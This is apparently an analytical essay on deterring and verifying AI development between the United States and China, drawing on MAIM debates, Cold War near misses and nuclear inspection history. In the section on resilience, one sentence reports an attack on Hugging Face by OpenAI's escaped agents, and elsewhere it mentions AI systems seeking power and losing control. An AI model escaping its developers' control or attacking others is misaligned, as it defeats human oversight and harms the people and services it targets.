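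Hendrycks and Khoja propose the intelligence recursion as the red line, and write that disruption would clearly be warranted once a rival crossed it. A recursion is much more specific than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they agree is too empty a threshold to affect a rival's behaviour. But it is still hard to tell when a recursion has begun. MIRI expects AI's usefulness to AI researchers to grow smoothly, and a model trained for ordinary programming will probably also become better at AI research. A company could also have a few people approve the AI's decisions, then deny that the work was fully autonomous.

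Hendrycks and Khoja's second answer is that deterrence does not need precise lines. American generals have indicated that they might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Nobody has announced exactly what a pilot must do to be shot down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO would never shoot.

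In both examples, only the response is in doubt, because a blackout is obvious and an aircraft shows up on radar. That doubt can make a state cautious. With a recursion, however, a rival might not know whether the act had happened at all, and this uncertainty can lead it to attack a project that has crossed no line.

A mild attack could also serve as a warning. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that if talks fail to make a state's limits clear, early acts of sabotage would show the rival that it had gone too far. This makes sense for open attacks, but a covert attack doesn't warn the victim if they mistake it for an equipment fault, and the warning is confusing if they cannot tell who did it.

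MIRI would prefer a much earlier line, based on things that outsiders can monitor more easily, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in data centres. This would delay useful AI as well as dangerous AI. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a recursion turns out to come too close to superintelligence, greater transparency could help states commit to earlier lines with wider margins. The disagreement is then partly about how much ordinary AI to give up for a clear signal that a line has been crossed.

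*Superintelligence Strategy* expects states to get this transparency by using the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because the threat depends on a red line that the state can monitor, and monitoring it may require those inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja say that deterrence can begin with what states can do alone, including espionage, and develop into international verification. That would avoid the circularity if espionage is good enough to monitor the red line before inspections begin.

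### Stopping a project or delaying it

Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so if a saboteur corrupts the process, they may notice quickly and restart from an earlier saved version. MIRI doubts that cyberattacks on the hardware would work much better. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. AI hardware is more varied and belongs to different organisations, and its operators could cut the power before an attack spread.

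David Abecassis, who wrote the MIRI analysis, also draws on tabletop exercises in which players act out an AI race between governments. American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides, but he had not yet seen espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halt AI development in a game. He admits that the sample is small, and the results of such games depend heavily on what their designers assume about sabotage.

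*Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, a 2025 RAND commentary by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, criticised MAIM. Mazarr restates their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay from early 2026. One objection to missile strikes is that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja want only to disrupt a particular recursion, which would need very large data centres. This objection is decisive against a plan to destroy a country's whole AI industry, but it matters less if a dangerous project depends on a few sites.

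The ease of copying AI models complicates any threat to destroy them. A trained model consists of weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, and its owner can copy them like any other file. Bombing the data centre that trained a model will not destroy copies held elsewhere. But the copies need chips to run on, and running 100,000 of them as researchers would take a great many. An attacker could slow their research by destroying the largest data centres, even if all the weights survived.

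That advantage will probably shrink. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better algorithms, better chips and training spread over many sites to let developers eventually go beyond today's frontier without giant data centres. They conclude that deterrence might slow AI for a while but is unlikely to halt it permanently. Hendrycks and Khoja concede much of this. They hope MAIM can hold off destabilising projects for some years, until states can move to arrangements they can verify. They also think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years.

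The value of a delay depends on the danger the saboteur fears. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States from 2022 to 2025. If a lead of that size threatened to become decisive, a six-month delay could cancel it, so a saboteur worried about American dominance would not have to stop the project for good. A delay does less to prevent loss of control, because it helps only if researchers use the time to make AI safer. A saboteur that uses the time to catch up may create a second dangerous project.

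Delaney mentions two more drastic possibilities. China might hide malicious code in an American model, or merely claim to have done so, leaving the United States unable to trust the model for military work. This would require few resources, and China could deny it. China might also explode nuclear weapons high above the United States, and the electromagnetic pulse would wreck power grids and electronics and set AI back by years. This would come much closer to stopping AI development than malicious code would, but it would mean using nuclear weapons against a nuclear power.

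### Willingness to risk war

Few people doubt that the United States and China would hack each other's AI companies. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that planning such disruption is already part of a military cyber command's job. The doubts are about whether either country would escalate further. Rehman and his colleagues think that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be reliable enough to justify starting a war, especially with no obvious threshold for an attack.

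Threats of retaliation might also deter sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which left open the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer some risk of American dominance to some risk of nuclear war.

Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same American threat as evidence that vague threats can deter. If they are right, the threat could also protect American data centres, at least from the more damaging attacks. They could answer that disabling one AI project is very different from blacking out a country, and that their proposal to build data centres in remote places would help to keep the two distinct. Delaney doubts that this distinction would hold in a crisis, because AI infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power that the victim may see an attack on it as larger than the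 attacker intended.

MAIM also conflicts with current norms, since governments regard training an AI model as a normal commercial activity and firing a missile at a data centre as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation. They expect this to change as governments grasp the stakes, and remark that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also argue that a bid for total dominance is itself coercive, and that sabotage against it can be self-defence. Attitudes to nuclear weapons did change, but it took 23 years to get from the first Soviet test to the treaty that limited missile defences. Governments would have to rethink AI much faster if a recursion might take only months.

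China might also see no need to take the risk. Its leaders could expect to stay close behind the United States, by stealing the leading model if necessary, and so never fall far enough behind to be at American mercy. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might be more dangerous. If it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models, it might prefer a preventive war.

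Delaney gives reasons for and against his third claim, which concerns the American response. The American public cares much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China, and the government could present a slowdown as its own decision about safety. China would make this easier by slowing its own projects too. But American leaders might see a concession as weakness. They might also think China was bluffing, since it has issued many "final warnings" that came to little.

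MAIM's more believable threats are also its weaker ones. A government will readily believe that a rival might corrupt a training run, but it can usually recover from that. It has more to fear from a missile strike, but also more reason to doubt that a rival would launch one. Escalating gradually might make the rival's determination clearer, as Delaney suggests, but it also gives the project more time to continue.

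### Secrecy, haste and nuclear-armed targets

A government that fears sabotage could hide its project, protect it better or try to finish sooner instead of giving it up. Rehman and his colleagues think that MAIM encourages haste, because a state that reached superintelligence before an attack could then use it to prevent one. Arnold expects both sides to resort to extreme secrecy and counterespionage. Each might then decide to attack first because it expects the other to attack as soon as it suspects a breakthrough. The RAND authors warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

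Better protection against cyberattacks and sabotage could make deterrence more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suppose that AI systems become good enough at finding and fixing software flaws to make cyberattacks ineffective, while tighter surveillance makes covert sabotage too difficult. Deterrence would then depend entirely on missiles. A state might fire at a data centre in the mistaken belief that its rival was training its most advanced system there, perhaps because the rival had begun to hide its work.

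The target of a strike would probably be in a country with nuclear weapons. Delaney notes that China does not seem to have long-range missiles that the United States would recognise as non-nuclear. American commanders might therefore have to decide how to respond while the missiles were still in flight, without knowing whether they carried nuclear warheads.

AI could make nuclear forces less secure. It could expose hidden submarines and missiles, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how a state might send AI-steered drones against nuclear command systems. A government that merely suspected its rival of having such abilities might put its own forces on higher alert. AI could also speed up military decisions until leaders had little time to use a hotline. A strike on a data centre would then be more dangerous than it would be today.

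Hendrycks and Khoja accept many of these dangers but blame the race to superintelligence for them. They say rational states could not avoid escalation without cooperative measures, and they propose measures to reduce that danger.

This is a fair defence against the charge that the MAIM proposal created the problem, but it does not settle whether governments should adopt its recommendations. A government that openly prepares to sabotage its rivals gives them a stronger reason to hide, and a state will find an agreement to leave data centres exposed attractive only if it expects others to keep it. The measures that would make MAIM safer therefore require some trust between states, though threats seemed necessary because states lacked that trust.

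Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing, but they are unsure whether a race or a deterrence regime would carry the greater risk of nuclear war. They are also unsure about the effect on AI safety. Slower progress would give researchers more time to make AI systems reliable, but states might also build systems to watch and outmanoeuvre their rivals, and such systems could learn to seek power for themselves. They think deterrence is most worth considering if there is strong evidence that a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage is close.

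### Near misses in the Cold War

Hendrycks and Khoja defend MAIM by pointing out that MAD did not fully meet its own conditions either. They argue that MAD succeeded anyway, so critics should not reject MAIM for falling short of an ideal.

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers were trying to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface near Cuba. They dropped small practice charges as a signal. The crew had lost contact with Moscow and did not know whether war had begun, and the Americans did not know that the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo. According to the best-known account, from one of the officers on the submarine, the captain ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be on board, helped calm him, and the submarine surfaced. Historians still disagree about how close the captain came to firing.

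The second incident took place shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, when a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Relations were very bad, since Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner weeks earlier. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He did not fully trust the new system, ground radar showed nothing, and he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile launches.

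Nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike may have helped during the Soviet false alarm of 1983 by making a quick response less urgent. They did not restrain the captain of the Soviet submarine B-59 in 1962, who had to decide immediately and could not consult Moscow. In both cases the outcome depended partly on who happened to be there.

The decades without nuclear war do not show whether deterrence was fairly safe or whether it was rather dangerous and the superpowers were lucky. If the chance of a nuclear war had been 1% every year, they would still have had about a 64% chance of avoiding one for 45 years. At 2% a year, they would have had about a 40% chance.

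A government that suspected an intelligence recursion might have weeks or months to check, whereas Petrov had minutes to decide. But Petrov knew roughly what a real attack should look like and could compare the warning with a separate set of instruments. Nobody has seen a recursion, and two intelligence agencies that rely on the same stolen documents do not provide independent checks.

For MAIM to work, people throughout a government would also have to understand it. On the day of the B-59 incident, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace by mistake, and President Kennedy is said to have remarked that there is always someone who doesn't get the word. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum apply the remark to AI, arguing that MAIM would restrain states only if they already believed in it, and that a single important official who did not could miss or ignore a warning.

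### Resilience in place of threats

Two RAND publications from 2026 draw a different lesson from the Cold War. Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD by making readiness to strike first its central rule. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, backed by good intelligence, continued investment in AI and, above all, resilience. By resilience he means protecting and dispersing AI infrastructure and preparing society to withstand cyberattacks and other disasters.

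Mazarr's plan depends on a forecast that superintelligence will emerge unevenly, through many small steps, with no single moment when one country can seize control of the world. He expected that the first serious incidents of misuse or loss of control might come within months. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped agents in July 2026 fits that expectation, but it is little evidence about whether a sudden shift in power could follow later. Mazarr also reported that neither the American nor the Chinese government seemed to expect such a shift, and he accepts that this could change if a clear threshold appeared.

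Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, make fewer assumptions about the path of AI. They want the United States to avoid disaster whatever course the technology takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down. Like Mazarr, they would make the AI industry harder to disrupt. They would also develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, so that a sudden advance would be less likely to lead to aggression.

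Resilience makes attacking data centres much less tempting, and it does not require leaders to threaten a war they would rather avoid. It offers less protection if AI progress turns out to be sudden. Rivals would then have fewer ways, short of war, to stop a bid for dominance or a project that its developers were losing control of, because the industry behind it would be well defended. Two parts of Mazarr's plan also conflict. He wants the United States to know as much as possible about China's AI programme while hiding and dispersing parts of its own. If China did the same, each government would find it harder to check whether the other's progress was as gradual as he expects.

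## International control and inspection

Governments that distrust each other can also agree on limits and let each other check compliance. The United States proposed such an agreement for nuclear weapons in 1946, when it alone had them, but could not secure one. In 1968 it succeeded with a much more modest treaty. The difference between these attempts is directly relevant to whether the United States and China could reach an agreement on AI.

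### The Baruch Plan of 1946

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the financier who led the American delegation, presented his plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb, from uranium mines to the reactors that produce plutonium. It would license and inspect safer work, such as making isotopes for hospitals. Only the authority could do research on atomic explosives. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

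In return, every state would have to hand over its mines and plants and let foreign inspectors travel across its territory. Baruch also wanted swift punishment for violators, with no permanent member of the UN Security Council able to veto it.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out the controls. The order mattered because either plan could break down halfway. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have revealed its mines and laboratories and given up its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Even if the plan had succeeded, the Americans would have kept the knowledge of how to build more. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its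 own.

The commission approved the American plan at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet agreement. Better terms might not have secured that agreement. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, and Soviet physicists started their first reactor on 25 December 1946, a few days before the vote.

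### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty asked for

*Arms Control Agreements*, a study from the late 1960s, recounts how the great powers turned to partial measures after the Baruch Plan failed. Under one of these, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 could keep their arsenals and promised only to negotiate in good faith about disarmament. All other members renounced nuclear weapons and agreed to let the IAEA inspect their civilian nuclear material, in exchange for access to peaceful nuclear technology. These members kept ownership of their reactors and could leave the treaty on three months' notice.

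The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not require either superpower to give up warheads or admit inspectors to its weapons sites. It also served a shared interest, since neither wanted more nuclear powers and Moscow feared a West German bomb.

The treaty locked in a disadvantage for everyone else, but most states accepted it. West Germany and Japan had American protection. Many smaller states had no prospect of building a bomb but good reason to want their neighbours not to build one. India, which had fought a war with China in 1962 and had no nuclear ally, called the treaty discriminatory and never signed. China and France could have joined as recognised nuclear powers but did so only in 1992, as noted in the *Foreign Affairs* essay that Minval published in Russian.

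### Whether mutual vulnerability had to come first

A common explanation for the difference is that the superpowers could agree only after each was able to destroy the other. The dates fit this explanation. The Baruch Plan failed during the American nuclear monopoly. The partial test ban came in 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and the first limits on long-range missiles in 1972, by which time both sides had forces that would survive a first strike.

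Several other things had changed by then. Stalin had died in 1953, the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, and from 1960 satellites let each side see much of what the other was building. Any of these changes might have been enough to make agreement possible.

Some agreements do not fit the explanation. In 1922 the United States, Britain and Japan limited their battleships, though none of them could destroy another. In 1959 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that kept weapons out of Antarctica and let each inspect the other's bases there. Agreement was easy because neither had forces on the continent. The two sides also did not need equal arsenals to reach agreement, since the United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union when they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963.

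Mutual vulnerability was therefore not necessary for every limit on weapons. But the superpowers never limited their own main nuclear forces without it, plausibly because a state that can already retaliate can accept a limit without putting itself at its rival's mercy. China's behaviour supports this explanation. It denounced the 1963 test ban as an attempt by the superpowers to preserve their monopoly and tested its first bomb the following year.

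Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, notes that some nuclear agreements rested partly on parity and mutual vulnerability, and that an AI race which might end in a lasting monopoly may offer no comparable basis for restraint. The United States and China are still vulnerable to each other's nuclear weapons. That would protect the weaker party to an AI agreement unless AI made nuclear retaliation unreliable, which both governments might fear.

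### Second place and a US–China deal

Peter Salib, a law professor, and the philosopher Simon Goldstein start from a similar point in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026). In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for "pacing", or slowing the development of the most capable systems. Salib and Goldstein argue that China will not join a pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to threaten to throttle China's progress, then give up throttling in return for a slowdown on both sides.

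The threat works by making refusal less attractive. Suppose, using arbitrary numbers, that catching up with the United States is worth 10 to China, staying behind under an agreement is worth 4, and staying behind without one is worth 0. If China has a 50% chance of catching up, refusing is worth 5, so it will refuse. If throttling reduces that chance to 30%, refusing is worth 3, so China will sign. The United States could get the same result by improving the terms until the agreement is worth more than 5. Baruch thought he had a strong bargaining position and did neither.

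China cannot make enough advanced chips to meet local demand, according to Hindustan Times' *China fears being caught in the crossfire of American politics*, and Chinese analysts admit in private that their companies would suffer greatly without American ones. The United States has tried to restrict a rival's supplies before. From 1944 it worked with Britain to buy up the world's best uranium ore, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to build a bomb. The Soviets found ore in Central Asia and Eastern Europe and had a bomb four years after Hiroshima. Advanced chips are much harder to make than uranium is to find, so restricting them might work for longer, but it would also give China more reason to develop its own industry.

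The United States also gains nothing from a threat if it carries it out regardless. L.A. Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) reported that the Trump administration restricted remote access to advanced American chips in November 2026. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* predicts that Congress will add further controls to the annual defence bill. Once restrictions are in law, a president cannot easily trade them away, and Beijing would have little reason to believe a promise to lift them.

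The Cold War precedent may not appeal to Chinese officials. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), the columnist recounts telling a counterpart in Beijing that American and Soviet nuclear coordination took more than a decade to build after the Cuban missile crisis. The counterpart replied that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union".

The United States might also be able to slow down without China's consent. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind the United States, and estimates that it would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies slowed, their Chinese rivals would have less to copy. The article concludes that limits on compute would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. This weakens the case for threatening China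 first. But a slower American industry would not give Washington any way to check whether a Chinese project was dangerous.

The form of the limit matters too. If each country had to stay at its present level, China would stay behind for as long as the agreement lasted. A common ceiling somewhat above today's best systems would let Chinese companies catch up, but it would end the American lead. The 1972 agreement on missiles allowed the Soviet Union more missiles, which both sides could accept because the United States had more bombers and more warheads per missile. An AI agreement could make similar trades, for instance in chips, energy or access to markets, if the two governments could agree on what each was worth.

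### What inspectors count

Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy analyst, and James McKeon observe in *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026) that writers on AI often conflate two kinds of nuclear verification. The IAEA checks that nuclear material inside a country stays in civilian use. Arms control verification lets the parties to an agreement check each other's weapons or tests.

The IAEA starts with a government's own accounts of how much uranium and plutonium it holds at each site. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, seal containers and install cameras. They aim to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" early enough for other states to respond. For plutonium, this is eight kilograms, roughly enough for a first bomb, and inspectors try to detect the loss of separated plutonium within about a month. They also wipe surfaces with cloths to collect tiny particles, which can show that a plant has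 enriched uranium beyond what it declared.

Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes how verification methods differ by treaty. For some treaties, Washington and Moscow used only satellites and presumably spies. For others, each side declared the number, type and location of its weapons, and the other checked those declarations with satellites, radar and on-site inspections that mostly involved simple measurement. For test bans, about 300 sensor stations around the world detect sound waves and airborne particles.

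Inspectors must learn enough to judge compliance without learning how to defeat or copy a weapon. Under New START, which limited long-range American and Russian nuclear forces, inspectors could count the warheads on a missile, but covers hid their shape. The Soviet Union at first objected even to observation from orbit. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, it condemned American photographic satellites as essentially no different from spy planes in its airspace. By 1972 the two governments had agreed not to interfere with the satellites each used to monitor the other. The change took about a decade and came after the Soviet Union had acquired satellites of its own.

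In Daley's example of how the same steps might apply to AI, the United States and China must declare in advance any training run that uses more than a set amount of computation. AI companies, cloud providers and operators of large clusters keep records that they cannot alter without detection. A jointly run secretariat compares these records with chip inventories and other evidence. If they do not match, it can ask for limited access to a site. The parties agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences will be.

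The inspectors would count chips and measure the computation they perform. They could detect a hidden training run if a cluster used more power than its recorded work required, or if chips were missing from the inventory. They should not learn the model's weights, the training data, the algorithms or anything about ordinary customers. Keeping these secret is difficult because a detailed record of what the chips did might reveal how a company trains its models. Daley adds that better AI analysis would help inspectors find violations but would equally help them infer secrets from the same data.

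The agreement in Daley's example requires only warning. This is less than a cap would require, because neither country has to stop at a fixed level. Even so, he thinks a country that expected its lead to become permanent would not want to give its rival that warning.

### Three inspections a year or seven

In early 1963, American and Soviet negotiators came close to agreeing on a complete ban on nuclear tests. Instruments could detect most explosions but could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect the sites of some suspicious tremors. It had earlier asked for as many as 20 inspections a year but now asked for seven. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, regarded inspections as an opportunity for espionage and offered three.

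Daley emphasises that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not the results of technical calculations. Suppose, for example, that instruments record 100 ambiguous tremors in a year, that ten of them are secret tests, and that inspectors choose sites at random. Three inspections would give them about a 27% chance of visiting at least one test site, and seven would give them about 53%. Neither number would guarantee discovery, but either might deter a government that feared exposure. In practice, inspectors would choose the most suspicious tremors, which would raise both percentages.

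The two sides also disagreed about how inspections would work, so compromising on five inspections might not have produced a treaty. The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors on site. Underground testing continued for decades and accounts for about three-quarters of all nuclear tests in history.

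AI negotiators could limit only what they can monitor from outside, as the 1963 test ban treaty did. That treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but the nuclear powers kept testing underground. A limit on very large data centres might also be worth having, but developers would probably continue their work if they could get the same results with smaller or scattered data centres.

### Chips compared with fissile material

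Plans to inspect AI usually treat advanced chips as the counterpart of the enriched uranium and plutonium in nuclear bombs. The comparison is more accurate in some respects than in others.

| | Fissile material | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Traceability | Inspectors can weigh it, seal it and detect its radiation | Makers can number each chip, but a chip in a box gives off no signal |
| Concentration of supply | Many countries mine uranium, and about a dozen can enrich it | One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of them |
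| Detectability in use | Enrichment can take place in a small underground plant | A large data centre needs conspicuous amounts of power and cooling |
| Reuse | An explosion uses it up | The same chip can do permitted work one day and banned work the next |
| Copying the finished product | Every bomb needs its own material | The owner can copy a trained model at almost no cost |

Production of advanced AI chips is concentrated in a handful of factories, so governments could record new chips as they leave. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC depends on a Dutch company, ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. This bottleneck, which has no equivalent for uranium, is the main reason to think that states could control AI hardware at all. It will weaken if China learns to make competitive chips in large numbers.

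Tracing chips after they leave the factory has proved difficult. American authorities accuse a Singaporean company of helping to divert restricted Nvidia chips to China, according to the L.A. Times. GZERO Media reports that the new American rule requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion. These problems arose under export controls that buyers wanted to evade and sellers had little reason to enforce strictly. An agreement requiring both governments to declare their chips would work differently, although each would still worry about chips the other had bought before it took effect.

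Nuclear accounting is inexact. Japan's reprocessing plant at Rokkasho is designed to separate about eight tonnes of plutonium a year, so a measurement error of 1% would amount to 80 kilograms, enough for roughly ten bombs by the IAEA's standard. If the world had ten million advanced chips and inspectors lost track of 1%, the missing 100,000 could fill a very large data centre. But chips wear out or become obsolete within years, while plutonium lasts for millennia, so a gap in the chip accounts would matter less with time unless better algorithms made old chips more useful.

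A more basic problem is that the same chips can be used for both permitted and prohibited work. Finding bomb-grade uranium where it should not be is enough to establish a violation, but an inspector who finds chips in a data centre still has to learn what they are doing. Inspections would therefore have to continue while the chips were running, which brings back the risk of revealing secrets.

Once a model has been trained, controlling the chips that trained it cannot prevent copying. A company may also publish a model for anyone to use, and an article in War on the Rocks notes that nuclear weapons have no equivalent. Inspectors could still limit how many copies ran at once by controlling large clusters of chips. But a treaty that aimed to keep a dangerous model from existing would have to work before training was complete, whereas nuclear inspectors can find and dismantle a finished bomb.

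### Checking the hardware

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker makes the most detailed case for optimism. He limits his argument to AI development that needs very large numbers of specialised chips, since this seems relatively easy to verify. He concludes that, with the right preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those nuclear arms control overcame. The preparation is substantial, since engineers would have to develop secure and affordable ways to check what hardware has done without exposing private information. Governments would also need to set up an incomplete system early, with the authority to close its gaps quickly once they had the political will.

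One proposal is for chips to keep a cryptographic record of their work. A developer would periodically save a fingerprint of the model during training. Inspectors could then have a trusted computer repeat a few randomly chosen stretches of the run. If the results matched the fingerprints, the developer's account of the run would probably be true, and the inspectors would not need to take the model away. They would still have to confirm that no other chips had been used for something else.

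In July 2025 Baker and four colleagues published a follow-up, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which sets out six layers of verification. They include security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. The layers are largely independent, so a government would have to defeat several of them to cheat. The authors acknowledge that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies. Location verification is simpler and has progressed further. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software that could help customers verify which country a chip was in. Knowing a chip's location helps against smuggling, but it does not reveal what the chip is computing.

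It is less certain whether hardware checks would withstand tampering by a determined state, which would have physical possession of the chips and years to work on them. The state might also distrust the monitoring equipment. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in chips sold to China, which Nvidia denied. Beijing would be unlikely to accept an American device that reported on its data centres unless Chinese engineers could take the device apart, and that might also teach them how to defeat it. American officials would have the same doubts about Chinese equipment. Nuclear negotiators reduced a similar problem by letting both sides examine the instruments and choose at random which ones to use.

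A threshold based on computation would also become outdated. If better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given capability every year, a system that required 100,000 chips today would need 12,500 in three years. Inspectors would have to look for ever smaller sites, or negotiators would have to keep lowering the threshold and bring more ordinary businesses under inspection. Baker's argument depends on dangerous systems continuing to need very large numbers of chips, so it is strongest for an agreement that begins soon and lasts for a limited time.

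Daley's main concern is that solving one of these problems can make another worse. More detailed monitoring gives more assurance but exposes more secrets. If inspectors see less to protect those secrets, domestic opponents of the agreement can use the added uncertainty to demand more access. Even a handful of inspections caused this quarrel in 1963. An AI system that extracted more information from every record would intensify it.

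*AI Verification*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, suggests one way to contain the problem in weapons that use AI. Inspectors would examine only the software that could control a regulated function, such as firing. This is promising for a rule about particular weapons, but training a general-purpose model has no such separate part to inspect.

The obstacles to inspection are easier to overcome than those to MAIM in one respect, because the inspected government would be helping, however reluctantly, instead of hiding its data centres from spies. That advantage disappears if either side decides it would win by cheating.

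### The IAEA as a model

UN Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed an equivalent of the IAEA for AI, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) reported. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has also pointed to the agency as a guide, according to AI Frontiers. The IAEA, which dates from 1957, has inspectors whom most governments accept, common technical standards and long experience of handling confidential information. An AI body could use all of these.

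The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers let the IAEA inspect only the civilian sites they choose to offer. An AI agency that copied this arrangement would inspect countries such as Brazil and Germany and leave the leading American and Chinese projects largely alone. The US–China agreement that most concerns writers on AI would need verification of the kind used in arms control, with each power checking the other or allowing a neutral body to do it.

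The agency's record of finding violations is mixed, and it depends on others to punish them:

- In the 1980s inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites while Iraq pursued a secret bomb programme. They discovered its extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. In 1997 the agency's board approved a stronger agreement that gave inspectors wider access in the states that accepted it.
- In 1992 inspectors' samples indicated that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had admitted. It refused a special inspection, eventually left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006.
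- South Africa built six warheads and dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991. Inspectors reconstructed its production records and found no sign that it had kept anything back.
- On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, the United States bombed its enrichment sites later that month, and Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors.

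Inspection worked best in South Africa, whose government had already decided to give up its weapons. In North Korea, the inspectors did their job, but their findings did not stop the programme. The IAEA can report a violation to the UN Security Council, but any permanent member can veto a response. The United States and China, the countries an AI agreement would most need to bind, are both permanent members and could each veto action against themselves.

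A June 2026 proposal from AMC (2026), a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University, aimed to reduce this weakness. It used the international body for chemical weapons as its institutional model, partly because that body has experience with private industry. A global network would monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud use, and inspectors would visit suspicious sites. Unusual computing activity would trigger an inspection automatically, because states tend not to request one when the suspected violator is backed by a great power. No government would have to make the accusation, but a great power could still refuse to admit inspectors. The proposal would also need a definition of "unusual" that excluded ordinary surges in data-centre activity.

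Miars, Riley and colleagues (2026), in the same centre's series, list other factors that separate a strong inspection system from a weak one, including the number of methods inspectors can use, how deep their access goes, and whether the parties or an independent body carry out the work. A US–China agreement might combine these differently at each level, with an independent body counting chips and the two governments' experts examining the most sensitive sites.

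### Critics of the nuclear record

In their September 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay on the trouble with the nuclear analogy, Panda and the political scientist Christopher LaRoche contend that the comparison makes nuclear governance look better than it was. Israeli air strikes, for example, destroyed reactors in Iraq and Syria. Libya gave up its programme under American and British pressure, and Argentina and Brazil changed course after they became democracies.

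The treaty may have done more than these examples suggest. It is easier to organise pressure on a state that has broken a rule it accepted, and the IAEA's samples gave other governments evidence against North Korea that spies alone might not have provided. The treaty may also have reassured states that never started a programme, which a list of cases would mostly miss. Panda and LaRoche's claim that the system could rarely stop a determined state that could withstand pressure is better supported. The United States and China would both fit that description.

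Critics can also cite recent events. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a replacement. That spring, the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended their review conference without consensus for the third time in a row. Kimball (2026) warned in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the United States, Russia and China were seeking to upgrade their arsenals.

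On-site inspections under New START worked for about nine years, until the pandemic interrupted them in 2020 and Moscow later refused to resume them. The treaty's collapse was not due to an inability to count warheads. This supports Panda and McKeon's view that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, and it means that better chips or cryptography would not by themselves secure an AI agreement. In *Inspections without Inspectors*, Morić and Korda (2025) propose that nuclear states continue verification in a worse political climate by relying on remote sensing and cooperating to make it effective, since Russia opposes intrusive inspections. Parties to an AI agreement could likewise begin with satellites and power data, accepting that they would miss smaller violations.

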